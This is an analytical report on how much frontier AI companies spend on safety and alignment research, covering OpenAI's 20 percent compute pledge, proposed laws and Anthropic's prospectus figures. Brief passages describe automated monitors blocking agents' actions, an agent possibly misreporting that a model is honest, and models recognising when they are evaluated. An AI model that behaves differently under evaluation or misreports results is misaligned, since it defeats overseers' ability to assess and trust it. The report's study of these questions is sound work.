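*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team, who said it never received anything close to 20 percent of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. They said the team got a much smaller amount in the company's ordinary quarterly budget, and managers routinely rejected its requests for extra chips between budgets. One source said nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20 percent, which could have meant 20 percent every year, 5 percent every year, or 1 or 2 percent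 at first and most of the rest in the fourth year.

Kahn's sources were anonymous, and some may have been unhappy with how OpenAI had treated them. But Leike said much the same under his own name, writing that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". According to Tech Brew, a later New Yorker investigation put the team's share at around 1 to 2 percent, on the company's oldest hardware. That is probably less than the team would have received at a steady 5 percent a year.

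The sources disagreed about why the team lacked computing power. Five told Kahn that the shortage worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever, then a board member, voted to fire Sam Altman. Sutskever lost his influence once Altman returned. Another source said the team had been short of computing power from the start. If so, the conflict with Altman can't fully explain the shortage, and OpenAI's leaders may never have treated the pledge as applying to their current budget.

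OpenAI refused computing power to the team it had described as its main bet and then closed the team, so the company clearly didn't do what most people had understood it to promise. It may still have kept to the exact wording of its pledge, because work by other teams could count and the four years don't end until July 2027.

Altman and Greg Brockman defended an approach to safety that emphasized testing models under development more than theoretical work for much more powerful ones. That could be a sensible use of money, but it isn't the research the pledge described. Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) reported in August that nearly half the company's staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence had left.

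### The senators' question

On 22 July 2024, Senators Brian Schatz, Ben Ray Luján, Peter Welch, Mark Warner and Angus King wrote to Altman about safety and employment practices at OpenAI (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2024). They first asked whether OpenAI planned "to honor its previous public commitment to dedicate 20 percent of its computing resources" to AI safety research. They wanted to know what steps it was taking to do so or, if it had no such plan, the actual percentage.

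OpenAI's Jason Kwon answered on 31 July that the company would keep its promise, BNN Bloomberg (2024) reports. He added in his letter that the promise was "always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company". The table compares the three versions of the promise.

| Version | Share of what | For what | Over what period |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's announcement, July 2023 | Computing power secured by then | Aligning superintelligence | Four years |
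| Senators' question, July 2024 | OpenAI's "computing resources" | AI safety research | None given |
| OpenAI's answer, July 2024 | Computing power it had secured | AI safety across the company | Several years |

OpenAI's answer kept the 20 percent figure but applied it to safety research, which covers much more than alignment, and dropped the four-year deadline. The original announcement had described the new team's work as "in addition to existing work" on the safety of products like ChatGPT. If OpenAI now counted that existing work, it could move toward 20 percent without any new alignment research.

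The senators' wording made this easier. They had replaced superintelligence alignment with AI safety, and they asked for a percentage only if OpenAI was abandoning the pledge. Kwon said yes and avoided giving one. The senators would have done better to ask how much computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and how much of it each team had since used for alignment.

OpenAI replied promptly and publicly to the letter, and also promised not to enforce agreements that stopped current and former employees from criticising it. But Altman had said in May that the company was already changing those agreements, so the promise may have been more a written confirmation than a new concession. The letter had no legal force because it was a request from individual senators.

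In another letter to Altman, Warren and Trahan cited an older OpenAI commitment, from March 2022, to invest in safety research even when doing so would "trade off with commercial utility". This commitment is even harder to check because it included no number. OpenAI could claim to have kept it by funding almost any safety work that didn't make money.

### A third of research budgets

In October 2023, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, by Bengio, Hinton and other leading AI researchers, asked for much more than OpenAI had promised. It called on large technology companies and public funders to spend "at least one-third of their AI R&D budget" on safety and ethical use, an amount it described as comparable to what they spend on making AI more capable.

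They argued that safety research was badly neglected, citing an estimate that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications were about safety. They also argued that companies can't solve the main problems by training bigger models. For example, a more capable model may get better at giving false answers that convince the person checking it. Without better safety methods, a careful company must either risk building an unsafe system or fall behind rivals who take more risks.

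A fixed share also has practical advantages over OpenAI's pledge. A company with a $9 billion research budget would have to spend $3 billion on safety, and $6 billion if its budget doubled. If a law applied the same share to every frontier developer, none would lose ground to its rivals by complying. But Bengio and colleagues addressed their call to companies and funders, and didn't ask lawmakers to require it.

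The paper also doesn't derive the one-third figure from any estimate of what the research would cost or achieve. Its list of problems ranges from reading a model's inner workings to reducing bias, so a company could meet the target while spending little on alignment. A sudden increase in funding might also outrun the supply of qualified researchers. Most of the paper's authors worked at universities, which would compete for the public share of the money. That interest doesn't make their argument wrong, but people rightly point out similar interests when a company asks for something.

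The hardest problem is separating safety research from other research. In its 2023 announcement, OpenAI named reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's ratings of its answers, as a current alignment technique. It also made chatbots much more useful to customers, so an accountant could reasonably record the cost as safety, product development or some of each.

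This overlap matters in the economic model in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026). Gan imagines a company that gives 50 percent of its computing power to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers. A regulator can increase the safety share, but has to limit both the service that customers lose and the delay to new models. Taking the extra computing power from customers doesn't change when new models arrive. Taking it from capability research gives safety researchers more time before each advance, but customers wait longer for better models and for the chips that become free when the research is finished. If those chips couldn't serve customers anyway, the delay would do less harm, and some of the extra computing power should come from capability research.

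In the model, moving computing power from customers to safety, with more of it early on, lowers the chance of catastrophe. If the chance at full speed is 75 percent, it falls to 51 percent, and if it is 25 percent, it falls to 14 percent. These figures depend on assumed levels of risk and an assumed effect of safety research, so they aren't forecasts.

Gan also tests a regulator that has to fix a constant share before knowing how well safety research works. Among the rules tested, this regulator does almost as well as one that knew in advance, unless safety work also makes models more capable. This is some support for setting a share despite the uncertainty. But much of the safety work companies do also makes models more capable, and spending early works better in Gan's model, which a law with the same percentage every year wouldn't require.

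### Bills that would require spending

In late October 2026, California state senator Josh Becker, a Democrat, announced the Frontier AI Safety Act. The bill would require major developers to dedicate a percentage of their research to safety, report those investments publicly and have them independently verified, according to KALW's *California lawmaker to introduce bill establishing safeguards for AI* (2026), which does not give the percentage. Becker compared using AI to boarding an airplane with a 10 percent chance of crashing. That same week, California legislators questioned AI executives at a committee hearing, according to Leathley's *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* (2026).

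The effect of such a law would depend largely on how it defined safety. Suppose it required companies to spend 20 percent of their research budgets on safety, and a company with a $10 billion budget already spent $500 million on alignment and $1.2 billion on security, content filters and tests for dangerous capabilities. To reach $2 billion, the company would need to add $300 million if all of that spending counted, or $1.5 billion if only alignment did. Companies would therefore have good reason to lobby over the definition, even if they didn't oppose the percentage.

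Verification would also be difficult. Gan notes that cloud providers can tell whether customers are training a model or running one, but that it is harder to tell safety research from capability research. An auditor would have to read project plans and decide what each experiment was for. Companies might also move staff or rename projects to meet the target. Requiring companies only to publish their spending would be cheaper and would let outsiders compare them, provided they all used the same definitions.

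The main duties in California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 do not set a minimum budget for safety research or require developers to publish what they spend on it. The opening findings of *California SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025) call for care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks" but do not specify a spending level.

The leading federal proposals take the same approach. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes bills that would require audits, a way to shut models down or standards for AI agents, and one that would ban superintelligence. It mentions no levy or requirement to spend a set share on safety. The FRONTIER Act uses a company's total spending on AI development to determine whether it is covered. Companies would therefore have to calculate that total, and Congress could ask them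 to report how much of it went to safety.

Neither side of the lobbying has made safety spending a priority. On 16 September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Encode and the Future of Life Institute, sent Senate leaders their minimum demands for a federal law. They wanted binding government standards, independent evaluations and freedom for states to go further. Anthropic's draft federal bill would require testing, safety plans and outside reviews, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), which lists no minimum spending on safety research among the bill's duties. Safety groups may care more about results than budgets, since a company can spend heavily on safety and still release a dangerous model.

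A law could also increase safety spending indirectly. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* reports that Senate negotiators were discussing a duty of care, under which the commerce secretary could ask developers for evidence of reasonable precautions. A company with almost no safety staff might struggle to provide that evidence. But Reuters couldn't establish what would count as "reasonable", and Trump suggested he wouldn't sign new rules.

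Congress could also use tax law to fund safety research. A July 2026 package from the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026) would deny AI data centres a valuable tax break unless they met high environmental standards. Congress could attach a safety research condition to the same kind of benefit. Alternatively, it could tax AI chips and give the money to independent researchers, an idea Gan attributes to the economist Charles Jones. A 1 percent tax on $100 billion of chips would raise $1 billion. Unlike a required share, the tax would take the choice of projects away from the companies.

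### When companies want public money

Companies have also asked the government to pay for safety work. In 2023, Dario Amodei asked Congress to fund research on testing. The federal testing that Anthropic requested in 2025, and that the White House's AI Action Plan took up, also needs public money. OpenAI's 2026 plan presumably does too, because it depends on CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office.

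Congress hasn't settled CAISI's future. Roll Call reports that the draft Great American AI Act would have written the office into law, making it harder for a later administration to close. The draft would have done the same for the National AI Research Resource, a programme led by the National Science Foundation that gives researchers access to computing power. But Saxena reported that none of the bills split from the draft had reached the House floor by mid-September.

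The trade group NetChoice generally supported that draft but objected to its "aggressive auditing regime" and data-sharing rules. This position makes sense for technology companies because taxpayers would pay for the research programmes, while developers would pay for the audits. Support for public safety funding is therefore weak evidence that a company wants strict regulation.

CAISI's tests benefit companies in several ways. Government experts can find dangerous flaws before release, sometimes using knowledge of foreign threats that a company doesn't have, and a good result may reassure customers. Developers that work with the office can influence its methods, as Khan warned about OpenAI's plan. A well-funded federal tester would also strengthen the industry's case that states don't need their own audits. The public still has reason to fund the tests, because it needs testers whom the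 companies don't pay.

Britain's government-funded AI Security Institute also tests frontier models. Developers can use its findings to fix their models at little cost to themselves, so they benefit from a larger budget for the institute whether or not they lobby for one.

Public computing helps a wider group. SB 53 set up a consortium to create CalCompute, a public computing cluster for AI research and safety testing, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. University researchers could use such a cluster to check companies' claims without asking those companies for computing power. Frontier developers could use the published results and hire the researchers, and chipmakers and cloud companies could sell equipment for the cluster.

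Proposals for public AI money often have little to do with safety. *The Schumer Report on AI (RTFB)*, a commentary on a 2024 Senate roadmap, notes that the roadmap led with a call for at least $32 billion a year for "AI innovation" and had no plan to pay for it. H.R. 6402, by contrast, would give researchers and technology developers grants to study and build safer models, according to Congress.wiki's *Ensuring Safe and Ethical AI Development Through Safe AI Research Grants*, which also warns that industry might influence the resulting standards. If frontier developers could win these grants, Congress would need to check that the money added to the companies' own safety budgets. Otherwise, a company that received $50 million could cut its own safety spending by the same amount, and taxpayers would be paying for research it had already planned.

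## What can be measured of company spending on alignment research

To tell whether a public grant has merely replaced a company's own safety spending, Congress needs to know what the company spent before. Companies publish very little about this. In one of the few published figures, Anthropic said that about 6 percent of the computing power it used for AI research in one week of July 2026 went to safety work. Combining that share with the company's accounts gives a rough dollar estimate of its safety spending, but spending on alignment research alone is much harder to isolate.

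### What counts as safety

News reports differ even on what Anthropic's 6 percent covers. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* calls it the share for "safety work", while Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* describes it as "safety monitoring". Monitoring means watching what AI systems do and stopping harmful actions, so it is safety work but not alignment research.

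The total can be several times larger under one definition of alignment research than under another. Suppose a company pays for all of the following from a $1 billion research budget.

| Activity | Cost | Running total | Share of budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | $30 million | $30 million | 3% |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | $20 million | $50 million | 5% |
| Monitoring of AI systems in use | $20 million | $70 million | 7% |
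| Security against theft and intrusion | $80 million | $150 million | 15% |
| Moderation of what customers do | $50 million | $200 million | 20% |

The company could truthfully say that it spends 3 percent on safety, or 20 percent, depending on which items it counts. The broad figure is legitimate, since a stolen model could do as much harm as a misaligned one. But spending on the last few items tends to grow with the business. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports that Anthropic traced 5 to 7 percent of its 2026 revenue to customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies. On nine months' revenue of $33.2 billion, that is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Catching such customers earlier would make the public safer, but it wouldn't advance alignment research.

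Spending on monitoring can also rise without any increase in alignment research. In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, and automated monitors checked their actions before they took effect. The online monitor blocked roughly one decision in 47,000, or about 21,000 in a month. If Anthropic doubled the number of agents, its monitoring bill would probably rise, and so would its reported safety spending.

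### What the accounts contain

Anthropic published its accounts because it planned to sell shares to the public. On 26 October it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus that American law requires. Reuters had already seen a September draft. In *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, Wang and Soni (2026) report that the draft gave no sum for safety research, and that Anthropic called its safety efforts "resource-intensive" and said the returns on them were unclear.

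Later versions of the filing may be more informative. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic added new text on AI safety in early November, and the company filed *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 17 November. But US accounting rules require a company to disclose its total research cost, not the purpose of each project. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors have to balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose, "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI". This lets them give up some profit for safety but doesn't set an amount.

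The accounts are more useful for showing Anthropic's total spending. In the first half of 2026, it spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least $5.93 billion of this went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude, compared with $2.38 billion for serving customers.

Research also involves salaries and other costs, and the published totals show the most these could be. Over six months, Anthropic had revenue of $16.29 billion and an operating loss of $0.69 billion, so its operating costs were about $16.98 billion. It spent $2.38 billion of that on serving customers and $3.2 billion on sales, marketing and partners' fees, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*. The remaining $11.4 billion covers research and general administration, so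 Anthropic probably spent between $5.9 billion and $11.4 billion on research.

Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports that Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs for the first nine months of 2026 were $14.4 billion higher than a year earlier, an increase of 329 percent. That implies a total of about $18.8 billion, with about $9.8 billion in the third quarter, more than in the whole first half. Rijo attributes the quarter's operating loss to $5 billion of short-term computing capacity.

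OpenAI discloses less about its finances because it has postponed its own share sale until 2027. The Information reported that OpenAI spent $6.7 billion on research and development in the first half of 2025, but that total doesn't show how much went to safety.

A prospectus may also be a poor guide to a company's commitment to safety. Investors can sue over misleading statements in it, so lawyers have good reason to keep promises out, whatever the executives intend. The blogger thezvi argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic plays down both the danger and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, to sound like a normal company. He may be right, but legal caution could also explain the wording.

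### What 6 percent is worth

Anthropic released the 6 percent figure in September 2026, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* dates the sample week to 13–20 July. If the share was the same throughout the first half of the year, 6 percent of $5.93 billion would be about $360 million, or about $710 million a year.

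The estimate for the third quarter depends on how Anthropic used the extra capacity. If research accounted for two-thirds of all computing costs, as in the first half, safety would have received about $390 million in three months. But the company buys short-term capacity when customers want more than it can supply. If all $5 billion of the extra capacity served customers, and research accounted for two-thirds of the rest, the figure falls to about $190 million. The yearly rate is then roughly between $700 million and $1.6 billion. These figures cover only computing, not safety researchers' salaries.

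These estimates are rough because a week is a very short sample. Safety's share of research computing can also change while the amount of safety work stays the same. For example, a company might use 100 units of computing power for research, including 6 for safety and 40 for training one large model. When that training run ends and the 40 units go to serving customers, safety's share of research rises from 6 to 10 percent, although safety still uses 6 units.

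Anthropic gave a second figure of about 12 percent for AI-driven research, the part of the work in which AI systems take the lead. Mint and Business Today present it as safety's share of the computing used for that work. If that reading is correct, the figure covers only AI-driven research, while safety's share of all research computing was 6 percent. AI-driven research would then have used at most about half of the total. Anthropic calls both figures conservative and says that computing power is an imperfect measure, because some safety research depends more on people.

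Anthropic says demand has consistently exceeded its computing capacity, so its safety research competes with paying customers for computing. In the first half of 2026, the company earned about $6.80 in revenue for every dollar it spent serving customers. If that average held, moving $100 million of computing from customers to safety would reduce sales by nearly $700 million. The actual loss would probably be smaller, because the company could turn away its least valuable customers first. Taking the computing from capability research instead would avoid that loss but, as in Gan's model, would delay better models.

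### Staff, papers and grades

Counting safety researchers avoids having to price computing power, but job titles are nearly as hard to interpret as budgets. OpenAI's Superalignment team had roughly 25 people in 2024, but other safety researchers at the company tested models or worked on safety within product teams.

In September 2025, Stephen McAleese, who tracks the field's size, estimated that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in companies, universities and nonprofits worldwide. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees a year later, according to Nolan, though many worked in sales, operations or other non-research jobs. The comparison suggests that the field is small, but it is little help in estimating how any one company divides its researchers.

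Published papers are easier to count than spending. Oscar Delaney, Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, found 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Ilan Strauss and colleagues looked at five companies and six universities, and classed 1,178 of 9,439 papers on generative AI, or about 12 percent, as research on safety and reliability. Their count is higher partly because they covered more institutions and years, but also because they used a broader definition.

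Safety probably makes up a larger share of a company's papers than of its research. A company that finds a cheaper way to train models has good reason to keep it secret, but publishing a paper on how to detect deception does it little harm and may improve its reputation. Suppose a company completes 90 capability projects and 10 safety projects, then publishes 20 of the capability projects and 8 of the safety projects. Safety would then be 10 percent of its research but 29 percent of its papers.

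The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, asks a panel of experts to grade companies on safety rather than spending for its AI Safety Index. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ overall, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI and Meta a D. No company scored above a D on existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI much more capable than today's.

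The panel judges what companies disclose and plan, so a company can raise its grade by publishing a better framework without hiring any researchers. The institute also has a position on how companies should behave, which makes the ranking more useful than the letter grades. The low marks on existential safety are still relevant, because alignment research is supposed to solve that problem. Anthropic could rank first because it spends more on safety than its rivals, but it could equally be because it writes more about what it does.

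### Money for outside researchers

Grants to outsiders are the easiest safety spending to verify, since the recipients can confirm them. These grants also pay for people whose jobs don't depend on a company. The table lists some of the main announcements.

| Source of money | Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund, from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and philanthropists | October 2023 | More than $10 million | Testing of frontier models |
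| Superalignment Fast Grants, from OpenAI and Eric Schmidt | December 2023 | $10 million | Alignment of superhuman AI |
| Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving | February 2025 | About $40 million | Technical safety research |
| The Alignment Project, led by Britain's AI Security Institute | July 2025, enlarged February 2026 | £15 million, then £27 million | Alignment research |
| OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI | October 2025 | $25 billion over an unstated period | Health and "AI resilience" |
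| Anthropic | October 2026 | $200 million | Economic and social effects of AI |

Two of these sums are much larger than the rest, but neither is a budget for alignment. The OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion pledge covers both disease research and protection against the risks of AI, with no separate figure for each. Anthropic's $200 million is for working with governments to study changes in the economy and society, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

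Programmes clearly devoted to alignment or technical safety are worth tens of millions at most, and companies provide only part of that. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, about a fifth of the enlarged fund. One philanthropic funder's 2025 call for proposals was larger than the whole project. In 2023, the British government committed £100 million to the taskforce that became the AI Security Institute, although much of the institute's work is testing rather than alignment research.

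Companies also support outsiders through fellowships. Anthropic's fellowship has paid about $3,850 a week for four months and given each fellow around $15,000 a month in computing power. That is roughly $125,000 per fellow, so 100 fellows would cost about $12.5 million. But fellows work on projects with Anthropic's researchers, so they are less independent than a university team with a grant.

Much more money could become available for alignment research. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that Anthropic has issued about 847 million shares to a public benefit subsidiary, which would be worth nearly $63 billion at the assumed price of $74 a share. Spending 1 percent of that on alignment each year would provide more than $600 million, many times the size of the Alignment Project. The seven founders have also made non-binding pledges to give away 80 percent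 of their shares. Neither the subsidiary's shares nor the pledges are alignment funding yet, and their value could fall.

### Outside grants as a share of research costs

Anthropic's known support for outside safety research can be compared with its research costs. How much it contributed to each shared fund isn't public, so its support is best given as a range likely to contain the true figure.

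The low case assumes that Anthropic gave a quarter of the AI Safety Fund's first $10 million, all in one year, and nothing else. That $2.5 million would be about 0.01 percent of the highest estimate of its research costs, $11.4 billion in six months or $22.8 billion a year.

The high case is a deliberate overestimate. It assumes that Anthropic paid the entire $10 million, the whole cost of the Alignment Project (about $36 million) and the cost of 100 fellows, all in the same year. The total, $58.5 million, is 0.5 percent of the lowest estimate of research costs, $11.9 billion a year.

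| | Outside grants | Yearly research costs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low case | $2.5 million | $22.8 billion | 0.01% |
| High case | $58.5 million | $11.9 billion | 0.5% |

The known grants probably amount to less than half a percent of what Anthropic spends on research, and perhaps far less. Anthropic's costs rose in the third quarter, which would lower the share further. For comparison, the company has given at least $40 million to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI regulation.

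OpenAI's share looks similar. It contributed about $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, or 0.06 percent of its estimated $13.4 billion in research spending for 2025. That estimate assumes it spent as much in the second half of the year as in the first.

The ratio could be too low if Anthropic has made large gifts that it hasn't announced. Nolan reports that Anthropic excludes share-based pay and non-cash charitable contributions from its adjusted profit. The adjusted and ordinary results in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* differ by $2.3 billion for the first half of 2026. Staff pay may account for nearly all of that, but if even 5 percent was gifts to safety research, those gifts would total $115 million, twice the high case. The ratio also leaves out free access to models, which can be worth a lot to a university team.

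Even the high case is less than a tenth of the $710 million a year that Anthropic may be spending on computing for its own safety work. A company has good reasons to keep most of this research in-house, where its staff can study unreleased models. But the company then chooses the questions and decides what to publish, and outsiders have few resources to check the results.

### Do these measures miss most of the work?

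Companies can reasonably object to any separate safety figure because much safety work is part of ordinary development. If an alignment team finds a better way to train a model to be honest, the company may use it in its main training run. That run would normally count as capability research, even though it also applies the safety method. On this view, Anthropic's 6 percent figure is too low.

But because safety and product work overlap, a company could use this argument to count most of its budget as safety. It could avoid the dispute by publishing two figures, one for projects it has no commercial reason to fund and another for everything that contributes to safety.

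A newer objection is that AI systems now do so much research that counting people is misleading. Anthropic says Claude leads 26 percent of its AI research and development, where "leads" means that it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The company has 30,000 agents, more than five for each employee. A team of 20 alignment researchers with hundreds of agents might run more experiments than 200 people could in 2023.

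This is a good reason to pay less attention to staff counts, but it doesn't show that alignment is catching up. Capability researchers have the same agents. If automation makes both groups ten times as productive, the balance between them doesn't change. It would shift toward safety only if safety teams got more of the agents or used them better. The 12 percent figure for AI-driven research is weak evidence of this, because it is a single measurement from one week.

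People may also be harder to replace in alignment than elsewhere. Timing a program shows whether an agent has made it faster, but if an agent wrongly reports that a model is honest, the error may go unnoticed. Anthropic's monitoring system flags about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work each week for further automated review, and about 50 of them reach a human. If progress is limited by human judgement, the number of experienced safety researchers still matters, however many agents there are.

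### What "at scale" could mean

The evidence supports the claim that Anthropic funds safety research "at scale", if that means a large sum by the standards of the field. Several hundred million dollars of computing a year is far more than any dedicated outside programme provides. The claim is weaker for alignment research, because nobody outside the company knows how much of the 6 percent goes to alignment. It can't be extended to OpenAI, Google or Meta without similar figures from them.

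The evidence suggests that alignment research does not make up a large share of a company's effort. Anthropic would have to raise its share more than fivefold to reach the one-third that Bengio and colleagues proposed, and more than threefold to reach the fifth that OpenAI pledged. Those targets define the total differently, but only a very generous definition would close such a gap.

People may also mean that safety research is keeping up with capability research, but one week's data can't show a trend. If a company's research computing doubles and safety's share stays at 6 percent, the computing used for safety and the computing left for making models more capable both double. Anthropic plans to publish its measurements regularly and to let outside evaluators working inside the company monitor them. After a year or so, the measurements should show whether safety's share is rising, provided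 the company doesn't change what it counts.

The most demanding standard for spending is that it be enough to solve the problem, and nobody can establish that from a budget figure. Wang and Soni report that Anthropic told investors its models may recognise when they are being evaluated, which creates "a significant limitation" on its ability to assess their safety. Spending ten times as much on the same tests wouldn't remove that limitation if the models still recognised them. A new method might, and it could be cheap or need far more computing than any company now gives to safety.
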